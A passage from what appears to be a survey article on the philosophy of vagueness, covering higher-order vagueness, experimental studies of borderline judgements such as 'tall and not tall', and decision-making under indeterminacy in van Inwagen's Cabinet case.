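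A near tie would also make plasticity harder to accept for "mother" than for "tall". If people had talked slightly differently, the cutoff for "tall" would have been a few millimetres away, and hardly anybody would mind, but the same small change could have given a child a different mother. Miriam Schoenfield makes a similar objection about moral words. She finds it plausible that loose use decides whether baldness ends at 1,000 or 1,001 hairs, since little depends on that, but not that it decides what is permissible. Domosławski considers this the most challenging problem for the epistemicist's account of meaning. "Mother" is not quite a moral word, but people attach duties and rights to it, so the objection has some force here too.

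The islanders are the most extreme example. Whether Edwin will apply "ave" to aeroplanes depends on whether he happens to look up before he walks past the landing strip. An epistemicist can deny that this accident affects what the word already meant. But then she must say that in one of the two stories Edwin misuses his own word or changes its meaning without noticing, and she cannot say which story.

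### Missing meaning or ignorance?

Waismann's examples do not show by themselves that the meaning of a word can be incomplete. He observed that no definition covers every possible case, and he seems to have inferred that some cases have no answer. Ben-Yami, who accuses Waismann of blurring semantic and epistemic points, says he seems to have thought that only definitions set boundaries. The inference would be good if that were true, but natural categories may set a boundary where nobody has given a definition, as perhaps they did for "gold". So to conclude that a case has no answer, we also have to rule out everything else that might settle it. Shapiro and Roberts include this requirement in their definition of open texture.

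Our hesitation is not good evidence that an answer is missing, because we also hesitate about hidden facts. Dorr argues in *Vagueness Without Ignorance* that the hesitation is different in borderline cases. If asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", you may not want to say yes or no, and he thinks that knowing more would not change this. That seems right about the glass but less obviously right about the two mothers, since people do look for further reasons there, and learning that male seahorses give birth might change somebody's mind.

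Confidence also does not show that there is an answer. Edwin answers confidently whichever way he first meets the aeroplane, but his answers in the two stories are opposite, although he had used the word in the same way before. His dispositions do not settle the matter either, because what he would say depends on where he is standing when asked. This is the best case for missing meaning, but Jackman stipulates that Edwin's beliefs support the two meanings equally, and few actual words have been used so evenly. "Mother" has a long history of use to examine, but even a complete record would leave open how much giving birth, providing the egg and the rule of one mother per child should each count.

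## Higher-order vagueness: can the borderline cases be marked off?

Since we often can't find out whether past use settles a hard case, we might leave hard cases for somebody else to decide, but we would first have to identify them. Suppose a club admits only tall men. The doorman admits the men who are clearly tall, turns away those who clearly aren't, and sends the borderline men to a committee. He can do this without knowing where "tall" begins, but only if he can tell which men are borderline.

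Marking off the borderline cases seems to require two lines instead of one. If men queue from tallest to shortest, there must be a last clearly tall man and a last borderline one. Most people find it hard to believe that one millimetre separates the tall men from the rest, and it is no easier to believe that one millimetre separates the clearly tall men from the borderline ones. So some men seem to be borderline cases of "borderline case". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

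We could give these men a group of their own, but that group would have boundaries too. Mark Sainsbury worked out the consequences in 1991, in a passage quoted in full by *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings* (Bobzien 2013). He starts with three groups and two boundaries. Making room for borderline cases at each boundary gives five groups and four boundaries, then nine groups and eight boundaries. After ten rounds there are 1,025 groups. Sainsbury thought it as crazy to say that there was a last heartbeat of his *definite* childhood as to say that there was a last heartbeat of his childhood.

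In 1923, Russell considered a rule much like the doorman's. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, quotes his remark that someone might seek precision by saying that "no word is to be applied in the penumbra". Russell replied that the penumbra has no exact limits either. Michael Dummett made the same point about adding a new word. If we called everything between a hill and a mountain an "eminence", some things would still be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences.

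### Repeating "definitely"

Supervaluationists use the operator D, "definitely", for truth on every admissible precisification, but other theorists need a word like it too. Fara (2003), in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness*, gives three kinds of reading: "it would not be misleading to assert that", "it is knowable that" and "it is true that". (She wrote *Shifting Sands* under the name Graff.)

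Let T(x) stand for "x is tall", D for "definitely" and ¬ for "not". Then x is a borderline case of "tall" if neither DT(x) nor D¬T(x) is true. If "definitely tall" is also vague, it can have borderline cases of its own, for which neither DDT(x) nor D¬DT(x) is true. We can go on adding Ds in this way.

Philosophers disagree about whether an extra D adds anything. Bobzien, in *If it's clear, then it's clear that it's clear, or is it?*, finds two ideas of clarity behind the disagreement. It sounds contradictory to say that something is undoubtedly sterling silver but that it is doubtful whether it is undoubtedly so. If this is a contradiction, whatever is clear is clearly clear, and DT(x) implies DDT(x). But if it is unclear whether a woman is in the bedroom or the bathroom, she may be in the bedroom. Similarly, if it is unclear whether a case is clear or unclear, it may be clear, so DT(x) does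 not imply DDT(x).

### Fara's argument with four men

Fara argued that one popular explanation of why we find no sharp boundaries leads to a contradiction. On this explanation, "tall" seems to have no boundary because a definitely tall man never stands next to a man who is definitely not tall. There are always borderline men between them. This is the *gap principle* for "tall". But we can't find a boundary for "definitely tall" either, so we need a gap principle for that, and another for "definitely definitely tall", and so on:

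- If a man is definitely tall, the next man is not definitely not tall.
- If a man is definitely definitely tall, the next man is not definitely not definitely tall.
- If a man is definitely definitely definitely tall, the next man is not definitely not definitely definitely tall.

The argument also uses *D-introduction*, the rule that we may infer "definitely P" from P. Fara was arguing against people who think "he is tall" is neither true nor false of a borderline man and who read D as "it is true that". They seem bound to accept the rule, because it seems impossible for a statement to be true when it is not true that it is true.

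Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, sets out the argument for a line of any length. Here it is for four men, of whom man 1 is tall and man 4 is not. (A real series would have hundreds of men, so that neighbours differed only slightly.)

1. Man 4 is not tall, so by the rule he is definitely not tall: D¬T(4).
2. By the gap principle for "tall", man 3 is not definitely tall: ¬DT(3).
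3. By the rule, he is definitely not definitely tall: D¬DT(3).
4. By the gap principle for "definitely tall", man 2 is not definitely definitely tall: ¬DDT(2).
5. By the rule, D¬DDT(2).
6. By the gap principle for "definitely definitely tall", ¬DDDT(1).
7. But man 1 is tall, so by three uses of the rule, DDDT(1).

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Fara explains the problem by imagining that you hold the first man in your left hand and the last man in your right. To show that "tall" has no sharp boundary, you move your right hand to a borderline man. To show that "definitely tall" has none, you have to move it again, and so on. With four men you need three moves, but there are only two men between your hands. A longer line has more men but also needs more moves, always one more than the number of men between your hands at the start.

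Epistemicists can easily reject the rule. For them, "definitely" means roughly "knowably", and a man can be tall without anyone being able to know it. Supervaluationists have more difficulty, because the rule is valid if validity is the preservation of supertruth. They must either give up a gap principle or change their account of validity.

### Cobreros: admissibility is vague too

Cobreros changes the account of validity. Varzi's definition, which applies to each precisification separately, would also block the rule, but Cobreros rejects it because every statement is true or false on a single precisification, which leaves no truth-value gaps. He suggests instead that it is vague which precisifications are admissible, so each precisification has its own list of admissible ones. A statement is true from the standpoint of a precisification if it holds on every precisification on that list.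 He calls the resulting notion of validity *regional*.

His model for four men has four precisifications, here named K to N:

| Precisification | Men who are tall | Precisifications it admits |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | K, L |
| L | 1, 2, 3 | L, M, N |
| M | 1, 2 | M |
| N | 1, 2, 3 | N |

L and N agree about who is tall but not about what is admissible. A statement is true from the standpoint of K if it holds on both K and L. It is true that man 3 is not definitely tall, because he isn't tall on K, and L admits M, on which he isn't tall either. But it is not true that he is *definitely* not definitely tall. This fails on L, because L admits N, and he is definitely tall on N. So line 3 of Fara's argument does not follow from line 2, and all the gap principles the argument needs are true together. Man 3 can be a borderline case of both "tall" and "definitely tall", so you don't need a new man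 for every move.

The drawback, which Fara pointed out, is that a statement can be true when it is not true that it is true. Cobreros answers that nobody can consistently assert both P and "not definitely P", and that we should expect the oddity Fara noted if "true" is vague. He also thinks that we can rarely point to a clear borderline case, and that disagreement about whether a man is tall is better evidence that he is borderline than agreement that he is borderline.

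This seems a reasonable concession for a supervaluationist to make, but it does not give her everything she might want. On M, man 2 is definitely definitely tall and man 3 is definitely not definitely tall, so the change between them is abrupt. Since L admits M, the gap principle for "definitely tall" is true on K but not definitely true.

### Williamson: knowing without knowing that we know

In *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?*, Mahtani explains a model of "definitely" that Williamson proposed in 1999 and that both epistemicists and supervaluationists could use. Each point in the model is a sharp interpretation of the language, and "definitely P" holds at a point if P holds at every point accessible from it. For an epistemicist, the accessible points are the interpretations that could easily have been correct without our noticing any difference.

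Suppose "tall" begins at 1,803 mm and could easily have begun up to 3 mm higher or lower. Then men are definitely tall from 1,806 mm and definitely definitely tall from 1,809 mm, because each "definitely" (D) raises the threshold by 3 mm. A man of 1,804 mm is tall but not definitely tall, so D-introduction fails, while all the gap principles are true. A man of two metres is definitely tall, but he does not meet the threshold for 66 Ds, which is 2,001 mm.

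Williamson argued that a statement that is vague at both the first and second levels is vague at every level. His argument assumes that accessibility is symmetric, so that if the boundary could easily have shifted from one place to another, it could also easily have shifted back. Mahtani replies that "definitely" is itself vague, since it is vague which interpretations are similar enough to count. Suppose "definitely" requires a margin of 3 mm at one point but only 2 mm at a point 3 mm away. The second point is then accessible from the first, but not vice versa. Without symmetry, vagueness might end after a few levels, and a doorman who used enough "definitely"s would reach a precise line. Mahtani shows only that Williamson has not ruled this out, and nothing about "tall" suggests that it happens.

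Williamson's model depends on the margin for error principle, which some philosophers have recently questioned. Dai (2026), following Dorst, argues that our inability to tell similar cases apart cannot by itself explain epistemic vagueness, and that we must also consider higher-order uncertainty.

Wright has a further argument against anyone who escapes the paradox by denying that what is definite is definitely definite. Call a man *absolutely* tall if he is definitely tall, definitely definitely tall, and so on for any number of "definitely"s. A man who is absolutely tall is also absolutely absolutely tall, because the extra "definitely"s were already included. Suppose it is absolutely true that no absolutely absolutely tall man stands next to a man who is absolutely not absolutely tall. A man of 1500 mm is absolutely not absolutely tall. If the next man up were absolutely tall, he would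 be absolutely absolutely tall, which the supposition rules out. So he is not absolutely tall, and since every step relied only on absolute truths, he is absolutely not absolutely tall. The same reasoning applies to each man in turn, up to the man of two metres.

An epistemicist can reply that the man of two metres isn't absolutely tall, as in the example with 66 Ds. It is harder to believe that Wright's example, the TV detective Kojak, isn't absolutely bald, because his scalp is hairless even under a microscope. Cobreros agrees that a man with no hair is absolutely bald. He therefore has to deny that the gap principles are absolutely true, and in his four-man model they aren't.

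### Bobzien: nothing is clearly borderline

In *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness*, Bobzien (2015) calls a case borderline when people with no impediment to judging it cannot tell whether the word applies. She accepts that what is clear is clearly clear, and adds that whatever is borderline is borderline borderline, and so on without end. On her view, there is therefore only one group of borderline cases, not a new group at every level. None of them is clearly borderline, and we cannot even be clear that there are any.

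Bobzien thinks that philosophers have confused two everyday uses of "borderline". In one, somebody sorting coloured patches into a blue box and a green box finds a patch that belongs in neither, and adds a third box for "borderline blue/green". He can tell that the patch is neither blue nor green. In the other, somebody can't tell whether a patch is blue. He has not found out that it belongs in a third group, and it may be blue after all. Sorting can go on producing finer and finer boxes, but Bobzien thinks the paradoxes arise only when we treat the cases where we can't tell as if they belonged in a box of their own.

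Wright's argument is a problem for her account even without the word "absolutely", because she accepts that what is clear is clearly clear. She replies that the gap principle for "clearly tall" may be true but cannot be clearly true. If it were clearly true, it would be clear that "clearly tall" has borderline cases, and on her account it is never clear that a word has borderline cases. Her logic, a standard system called S4M, is known to be consistent.

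One objection is that there are obviously clear borderline cases, such as the man of 180 cm. Bobzien answers that if you can tell him apart from both the clearly tall men and the clearly not tall men, you have put him in a third category. Another objection is that I can sometimes tell that I can't tell whether a man is tall. She replies that I may only be reporting that *I* can't tell, and somebody better placed might be able to. If I really could tell that nobody can, something about the man would distinguish him from the clear cases.

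These replies are consistent, but accepting them means giving up something that seems obvious. Most people would say it is perfectly clear that nobody could settle whether the man of 180 cm is tall. Bobzien may be right that they are confusing this with how easily they can put him in the middle group, but she needs this diagnosis to be right in every case.

### Wright and Raffman: doubts about the phenomenon

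Raffman finds it telling that speakers don't ordinarily talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that speakers also avoid repeating "know", because the result is confusing, even though it makes sense. They add that we can construct a sorites paradox for "borderline" as easily as for "tall". These replies seem to answer Raffman's point, since what people say doesn't show much about which sentences would be true.

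Wright has a more basic doubt about Dummett's claim that "eminence" would have unclear edges. The claim is a prediction about how people would use a new word, and Wright asks how Dummett could know this without trying it. The new word might also change the old ones. Suppose a small child is sorting red bricks into one bin and blue bricks into another. He will probably put some reddish purple bricks in with the red. If we give him a bin for purple, he will move some of them there, so "red" now covers less than it did. In that case, the unclear edges of the new groups would not be evidence of higher-order vagueness in "red" as he first used it.

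The other reason for believing in higher-order vagueness is that we can go from red to orange, or from tall to not tall, without noticing any abrupt change. Wright argues that no description of every stage could be both complete and free of abrupt changes, whatever words we use. If the closest two stages with incompatible descriptions are neighbours, the change between them is abrupt. If they are not, the stage just after the earlier one has a description compatible with both of theirs. That description leaves open whether the earlier one still applies, so it is incomplete.

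Precise words are enough to describe a gradual change if we don't ask for complete descriptions. Suppose Johnny grows from 5 feet to 6 feet during his teens. We can say that he is exactly 5 feet tall, then 5 feet give or take an inch, then exactly 5 feet 1 inch, then 5 feet 1 inch give or take an inch. None of these descriptions is vague, and no two neighbouring ones conflict.

So Wright does not accept the gap principles. He thinks we perceive no abrupt change because our powers of discrimination are limited, and that it is a mistake to conclude that there is no abrupt change among the men themselves. As with bivalence, he neither asserts nor denies that there is a last tall man. His argument seems good against anyone who infers endless levels of borderline cases from a smooth transition. But it does not help the doorman, who at some point still has to stop letting men in without asking.

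### Fine: borderline only in company

Fine's 2020 view removes the levels by denying that any man is borderline by himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares borderline status to the bubble in a spirit level, which has to be somewhere but isn't attached to any particular place. It also compares "borderline" with "heavy", since a book is heavy only in a gravitational field and a case is borderline only relative to a range of cases. A series running from early objects that are not books to clear examples of books is enough to show that "book" is vague, even if no object in it is intrinsically doubtful.

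If no man is borderline by himself, no man is on the edge of being borderline by himself. Wright reports that Fine can also accept that no tall man in the line stands next to one who isn't tall. That would normally restart the sorites paradox, since man 1 is tall, so man 2 must be tall, and so on down the line. Fine blocks it by rejecting the rule that from "A" and "not both A and B" we may infer "not B". But we use this rule constantly. If I know that it is Monday and that it can't be both Monday and Sunday, I conclude that it isn't Sunday. Fine doesn't claim that such inferences go wrong, but he has to explain when we may rely on them.

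### The doorman's rule

Each account makes it hard to follow the instruction "decide the clear cases and refer the borderline ones". If Williamson is right, men stop being clearly tall at an exact height, but the doorman cannot know what it is. If Bobzien is right, the doorman can never know that a particular man is borderline. If Fine is right, the doorman must suspend judgement about somebody in the queue, but there is no particular person about whom he must do so.

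Telling him to refer men whenever it is unclear whether he should doesn't help, because it only moves the unclear line further out. Suppose he goes as far as possible and refers everyone who is neither absolutely tall nor absolutely not tall. On the figures used above for Williamson's model, no man of any height is absolutely tall, so he refers everyone. Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, points out that if some men are absolutely tall, sorting every height by this rule requires a sharp line between them and the rest, which is as hard to believe in as the first line.

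Rinard concludes that if we want to avoid such lines, we must accept that no set of categories, even an infinite one, can sort every case if each category specifies whether its members are as clearly tall as anyone could be. Nor can we separate the cases we can sort from the rest, because that would create the same line again. We can still describe some cases accurately. For example, every man over 190 cm is clearly tall and every man under 170 cm is clearly not, but this doesn't specify where the clearly tall men end.

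The doorman can use a rule of this kind by letting in men over 190 cm, turning away men under 170 cm and referring everybody else. Both lines are exact, so he needs only a measuring stick to apply them. The club can draw each line anywhere that is obviously safe, without having to find the first safe place. The rule admits a man of 190.1 cm immediately and refers a man of 189.9 cm, who will also get in after a wait, but it doesn't imply that only one of them is tall.

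The drawback is that the committee sees many men whom the doorman could have dealt with himself. If men's heights average 178 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, about five men in six are between 170 and 190 cm. With lines at 177 and 183 cm, the committee would see only about a third of the men, but it would be much less obvious that everyone outside the lines was a clear case. How far apart the lines should be depends on how the burden of a referral compares with the harm of wrongly treating a borderline man as clear.

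The club could instead tell the doorman to refer a man whenever he hesitates. This is easy to follow, and it fits Bobzien's remark that "I can't tell" may be only about the speaker. But he might hesitate over a man on Monday and let him in on Tuesday, and another doorman might hesitate over different men. Wright's brick example also suggests that the doorman will hesitate more once he can refer people, so he may count fewer men as clearly tall.

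Referring a man to the committee does not produce a correct answer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Asgeirsson's point that, in a borderline case, a judge is no better than anyone else at answering "is this drunk driving?" but may be better at answering "should we count this as drunk driving?", because she knows more about what the legislators intended. The committee may likewise know what the club is for, but it is no better than the doorman at telling whether the man is tall. When it is unclear whether a case is borderline, it can also be unclear whether a judge has the authority to decide it this way.

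Generous lines work best when there is a scale to draw them on. There is no scale for the two mothers, but an exact rule could still refer every case in which one woman supplied the egg and another gave birth. Such cases are like 14 in Fine's example of "nice" numbers. The two rules for "nice" leave 14 undecided, but it is clear which numbers they leave undecided.

However, nobody could have written the rule about mothers before someone had thought of egg donation. A general instruction to refer anything unlike the earlier cases would be as vague as the word itself. A rule that listed the clear cases and referred everything else would be exact, but it could let unforeseen cases through. Waismann's strange metal passes every chemical test for gold, so a chemist working from a list of those tests would call it gold without referring it.

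## What experiments show about borderline judgements

Psychologists have found that people can be inconsistent when they classify ordinary things. In 1978 Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether various things belonged to everyday categories. According to Égré, everyone can see that a car is a vehicle, but people disagreed about whether an elevator is one, and some contradicted their own earlier answers.

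Peirce expected this sort of wavering. Hampton's similarity theory also allows for it, if people have different standards for "similar enough" and a person's standard can shift. But an epistemicist can explain the result just as easily, since people also disagree and change their minds about how many countries Africa has, even though that question has a correct answer. Later experimenters therefore looked for results that some of the theories would rule out.

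### The shortest tall man and the tallest man who isn't

In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (1999), Bonini, Osherson, Viale and Williamson reported a series of studies with 652 students at Italian universities. They asked some of the students for the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and others for the greatest height that makes it false. The second height should be greater than the first if speakers are willing to apply both "tall" and "not tall" to borderline cases, as subvaluationism suggests, and smaller if they apply neither.

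In one study, people put the smallest height at which it is true to call a man tall at 179.6 cm on average, and the greatest height at which it is false at 164.1 cm. For "old", the corresponding ages were 77 and 62. A supervaluationist would predict such gaps, because a man between the two heights is tall on some admissible precisifications and not on others. Bonini and colleagues instead concluded that people treat "tall" as having a sharp boundary whose location is unknown. If people think it worse to apply a word wrongly than to withhold it wrongly, they will leave a safety margin on each side of the boundary.

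To support this, the experimenters asked other students about the average height of 30-year-old Italians, which has an exact value that most people don't know. The answers again left a gap. On average, students said that a man must be at least 171.5 cm to be of average height or taller, and at most 150.5 cm to be shorter than average. This shows that ignorance can produce a gap, but not that it produced the gap for "tall".

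Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, doubt the comparison itself. The question described a man of average height as "not too tall and not too short", so the students may have understood "average" loosely, which would make both questions about vague expressions.

They also found an ambiguity in the question about "tall". It asked for the smallest height, but the students answered by filling in a blank in a sentence meaning only that it is true to call men of a certain height or more tall. Someone who thinks tall men start at 170 cm could truthfully write 180 or even 500, since every man above those heights is tall too. Serchuk and colleagues gave some Canadian students the original wording, in English, and asked others directly for the smallest height at which it is still true to call a man tall.

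| | Smallest height at which "tall" is true | Greatest height at which "tall" is false |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, Italy | 179.6 cm | 164.1 cm |
| Original wording, Canada (283 students) | 182.5 cm | 177.3 cm |
| Direct question, Canada (158 students) | 166.9 cm | 173.5 cm |

With the direct question, the gap for "tall" turned into an overlap, and the gaps for "old" and for "long" (said of films) disappeared. Bonini and colleagues thought a subvaluationist should predict an overlap, but Serchuk and colleagues don't claim this one as evidence for subvaluationism. The answers also varied widely. The standard deviation for the greatest height in the last row was 68 cm, so at least a few students must have written absurd numbers.

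A more basic problem is that participants in both versions are asked for a boundary, which presupposes that there is one. A consistent epistemicist would leave the answer blank, because she thinks nobody knows where the boundary is. Some of the Canadian students did so, and some wrote that the question was absurd. Serchuk and colleagues conclude that nearly every theory can explain every possible result of such an experiment. For example, an epistemicist could explain an overlap by saying that people guess boldly, as students often do in exams.

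### Tall and not tall

Contradictions look like a better test. Epistemicists and supervaluationists hold that "he is tall and not tall" is false of every man, and most degree theorists allow it to be at most half true. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of a police line-up. The five men in it were between 5 feet 4 and 6 feet 6 inches tall. For each man, the students marked four statements as true or false, or ticked "can't tell". The man in the middle of the range was 5 feet 11 inches, which is 180 cm, and they answered as follows about him:

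| | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 35 | 34 | 7 |
| He is not tall | 19 | 51 | 6 |
| He is tall and not tall | 34 | 31 | 11 |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 41 | 32 | 3 |

The students were readier to reject a statement than to accept its opposite. Fifty-one of them denied that he was not tall, but only 35 said that he was tall. Alxatib and Pelletier take this to support theories on which neither statement is true. Bonini and colleagues could say that cautious people prefer to reject a doubtful statement, but cautious people ought to tick "can't tell", and fewer than one in ten did. (A referee suggested that people may not like to admit that they can't tell.)

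The third row is more surprising, because more students accepted the contradiction than rejected it, and in a pattern that none of the standard theories predicts. Of the 34 who accepted "he is tall and not tall", only one also accepted both "he is tall" and "he is not tall", while 11 rejected both. Subvaluationism predicts the reverse, since it counts both halves as true but not the conjunction. Degree theories that use the minimum rule don't fit the results either, since they never make a conjunction truer than its less true half.

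Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" can mean either "tall on every admissible precisification" or "tall on at least one". Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they hold that we expect speakers to be as informative as the conversation requires, so hearers choose the stronger meaning where they can. The 180 cm man is neither "tall" nor "not tall" on the strong readings, so people reject both statements. But nobody could be both tall and not tall on the strong readings, so hearers of "tall and not tall" look for a reading that some man could satisfy. The only one is "tall on at least one precisification but not on all", which is what it means to be borderline. The same idea may explain why 22 students said both that the man was tall and not tall and that he was neither tall nor not tall.

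This explanation works well for the 11 students who rejected both halves. It works less well for another 19, who accepted the contradiction but marked one half true and the other false, as a believer in classical logic would. An epistemicist can also use this explanation. If people mean "somewhere in between" by "tall and not tall", they aren't agreeing with a contradiction, and the result is not evidence against classical logic.

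### The circle and the square

Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, showed 149 undergraduates at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of shapes, each a circle and a square. In the first pair the circle was as far from the square as the slide allowed, and in the last it touched the square. Each student rated one of four sentences for all seven pairs, from 1 for "disagree" to 7 for "agree". One of the four was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", while another denied both that the circle was near the square and that it wasn't.

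Average agreement was just above 2 for the first and last pairs and peaked at 4.1 for the third. The ratings of 76 students rose to a peak somewhere in the middle and then fell. Only 14 rated every pair 1, which is what we would expect from people who think that contradictions are always false.

The peak of 4.1 understates how strongly individual students agreed, because they gave their highest ratings to different pairs. The average of each student's highest rating was 5.3, and more than half of them gave a 6 or a 7 to at least one pair. A peak near 4, the middle of the scale, would fit degree theories, on which a contradiction is at most half true. But a degree theorist has to explain why people would agree fully with something half true. Ripley suggests the theorist could say that a 7 sometimes expresses half-hearted assertion, but then we would need another way to measure how far people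 agree.

A contextualist could say that the standard for "near" changes in the middle of the sentence, so that the circle is near by one standard and not near by another. Ripley tested one version of this by including sentences in which "near the square" occurs only once, such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square". A speaker who turns her head halfway through "Mona sees you, and Louie sees you" can use "you" for two different people, but she can't do this with "Mona sees you, and Louie does too". If "near" worked the same way, students should have agreed less with the sentences that use it only once, but they did not. A contextualist can still say that people judge the two halves in turn and that their standard shifts in between. Ripley names Graff's theory as one that could say this.

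Ripley thinks that this and his own view explain the results best. His view is a form of dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, and it implies that a borderline circle really is both near the square and not near it. He has to explain why people did not agree even more strongly. The line-up is a bigger problem for him, because if "he is tall" and "he is not tall" were both true of the 180 cm man, we would expect more than three of the 76 students to mark both as true.

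Epistemicists and supervaluationists have to say that many of Ripley's students either made a mistake or did not take the sentence literally. Ripley finds a mistake unlikely, since the students could see the shapes clearly and had time to think. He adds that the errors philosophers have already attributed to speakers would not explain the responses. Eklund and Sorensen think we are disposed to believe that tiny differences don't matter, but that would lead people to rate all seven pairs the same. He also rejects the idea that the sentences are idioms for "borderline", because there would have to be four such idioms, and it would be hard to explain how they arose. Alxatib and Pelletier's explanation seems to avoid this objection, since it derives the borderline reading from the ordinary meanings of the words and a general rule of conversation.

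### Judging in order

If Raffman is right that several stopping places in a series are equally good, factors unrelated to the word's meaning, such as the order of the cases, should affect where a speaker stops. Her own experiment supported this prediction. When the series was reversed, speakers who had switched words kept using the new word past the point where they had first switched.

Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and Ripley looked for a similar persistence in *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* (2013). In two studies, people classified coloured squares on the borders between green and blue and between yellow and orange. People dropped their starting category sooner, although the experimenters had expected them to keep it for longer. Somebody who started with clearly green squares might call a middle square blue, while somebody who started with clearly blue ones might call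 the same square green. Raffman has reported both this contrast effect and persistence.

Both effects fit Raffman's theory, because the same square gets different names although nothing about it has changed. The contrast effect fits less well with Graff's and Shapiro's idea that we feel bound to treat similar neighbours alike, since this should make people slower to switch. Shapiro can reply that his theory allows the switch anywhere in the borderline region, but then it does not predict which effect we will find.

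An epistemicist can point out that order also affects judgements about precise matters. A suitcase feels lighter if you have just lifted a heavier one, although its weight has not changed. The comparison would be better if the order effect with colours were entirely visual, but Égré and his colleagues did not find the effect when people matched colours instead of naming them, so it seems to depend at least partly on the words. That still does not show that both names people gave the same shade were correct.

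Both theories can also accommodate the minority of Raffman's participants who draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. A supervaluationist can say that these speakers have adopted one admissible precisification. An epistemicist will say that if they draw the line in different places, at most one of them can be right, and only by luck.

### Where people draw the line and where it is

Researchers can model these judgements without making any claim about truth. Égré proposed in 2017 that we perceive heights with some random error and compare them with a standard that can move. In his model, "clearly tall" requires a higher standard than "tall", and the model also yields patterns of agreement with "tall and not tall". In his encyclopedia article, Égré illustrates a simpler version in which the threshold for "tall" varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm counts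 as tall half the time, a man of 185 cm about 84% of the time and a man of 175 cm about 16%. An epistemicist can treat the varying thresholds as guesses about one boundary, and a supervaluationist can treat them as admissible places to draw the line.

Ripley recommends comparing theories by the extra assumptions each needs to explain what people say. This is sensible, and needing a new kind of mistake to explain every experiment counts against a theory. But the comparison cannot refute epistemicism, because epistemicists hold that the boundary may lie where nobody judges it to be. On their view, even if every student had put the smallest tall height at 180 cm, they could all have been wrong.

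Williamson can't ignore the experiments entirely, though, because he thinks a word's meaning depends on how people use it, and these answers are examples of use. They also show how hard it would be to work out a boundary from that use. In Canada, changing the question lowered the average minimum height for "tall" by more than 15 cm. In the line-up, the students split almost evenly over whether the 180 cm man was tall, but most denied that he was not tall. Use is therefore balanced if we go by the first statement but favours "tall" if we go by the second.

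Unforeseen cases are even harder to test. Of these examples, the elevator is most like the case of the two mothers, because no single scale decides what counts as a vehicle, but elevators are not new. Experimenters could ask people today which of the two women is the mother, but they would already have heard of egg donation. Their answers might also depend on which woman the question mentioned first, much as Edwin's answer depended on how he first came across the aeroplane.

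## Does it matter for action which view is true?

The experiments do not show whether a borderline case has a hidden answer, but someone who has to act may still want to know. If there is an answer that she cannot find out, she can weigh the possibilities by how likely they are, as she would for a coin that has landed out of sight. If there is no answer, it is less clear what she should weigh. This hardly matters for the man of 180 cm, because little depends on whether we call him tall. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, therefore uses a case in which the person choosing has a great deal at stake.

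### Alpha, Omega and the broker

In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen imagines a machine called the Cabinet, which disrupts people's minds and bodies so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who steps out is the person who went in. A man called Alpha is about to step in, and the person who steps out will be called Omega. Omega might have only some of Alpha's memories and plans. A broker offers Alpha a deal. If he pays 100 dollars now, Omega will receive thousands. If he refuses, he can spend the 100 dollars on a party. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself.

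Williams counts a life that ends at the Cabinet as −100, the years after it as +100, the riches as +100 and the party as +10. The results are:

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

Suppose that Alpha treats his survival as an unknown fact and has a credence of 0.5 in it. He can then average each row:

- Invest: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
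- Refuse: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

So he should invest. He gives up a party worth 10 for a chance of riches worth 100, which is worthwhile if his credence that he will survive is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, both acts average −80, and below that he should refuse.

An epistemicist thinks that Alpha either is or is not Omega, so she can naturally advise him to reason like this. But epistemicism does not settle which credence he should have. Wright complained that we have no idea what would justify even a tentative belief about where a hidden boundary lies. This matters here because investing is better at a credence of 0.5 and refusing is better at 0.05. A degree theorist who follows Smith in taking credence to be expected degree of truth will also invest if it is half true that Alpha is Omega. But someone who thinks that there is no hidden fact, and that truth does not come in degrees, has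 no obvious way to combine the two columns.

### Four patterns of behaviour

Williams imagines repeating the offer many times, either with exact duplicates of Alpha or by wiping Alpha's memory after each offer, and varying the prize. He describes four patterns:

- *Universal acceptance*: Alpha always invests, whatever the prize.
- *Universal rejection*: Alpha always refuses, whatever the prize.
- *Threshold*: Alpha refuses every prize below a certain amount and accepts every prize above it.
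- *Inconstant*: Alpha sometimes invests and sometimes refuses, even when the prize is the same.

If Alpha's credence is 0.5, the epistemicist advises him to invest whenever the prize is worth more than 20. The expected value of investing is then more than 10, which is what the party is worth to him.

Williams arrives at the inconstant pattern by ruling out the others. He assumes that personal identity is what matters in survival, so a self-interested Alpha should care about Omega's welfare if and only if he is Omega. If Alpha is right to refuse every offer, he is right to ignore Omega's welfare, so he is not Omega. If he is right to accept every offer, then by the same reasoning he is Omega. Both conclusions conflict with the assumption that it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega.

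Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, a draft of the same paper, argues against the threshold from two premises. The first is that every statement is true or false, even when it is indeterminate which. The second is that if Alpha's threshold does not come from ignorance, the best way to make sense of it is to suppose that truth comes in degrees, so that he cares about Omega to the extent that it is true that he is Omega. (Williams takes this from David Lewis's work on personal identity.) Epistemicists can therefore accept a threshold because they can attribute it to ignorance, and degree theorists can accept one because they hold that truth comes in degrees. Philosophers who keep classical logic and two truth values but reject epistemicism are left with inconstancy.

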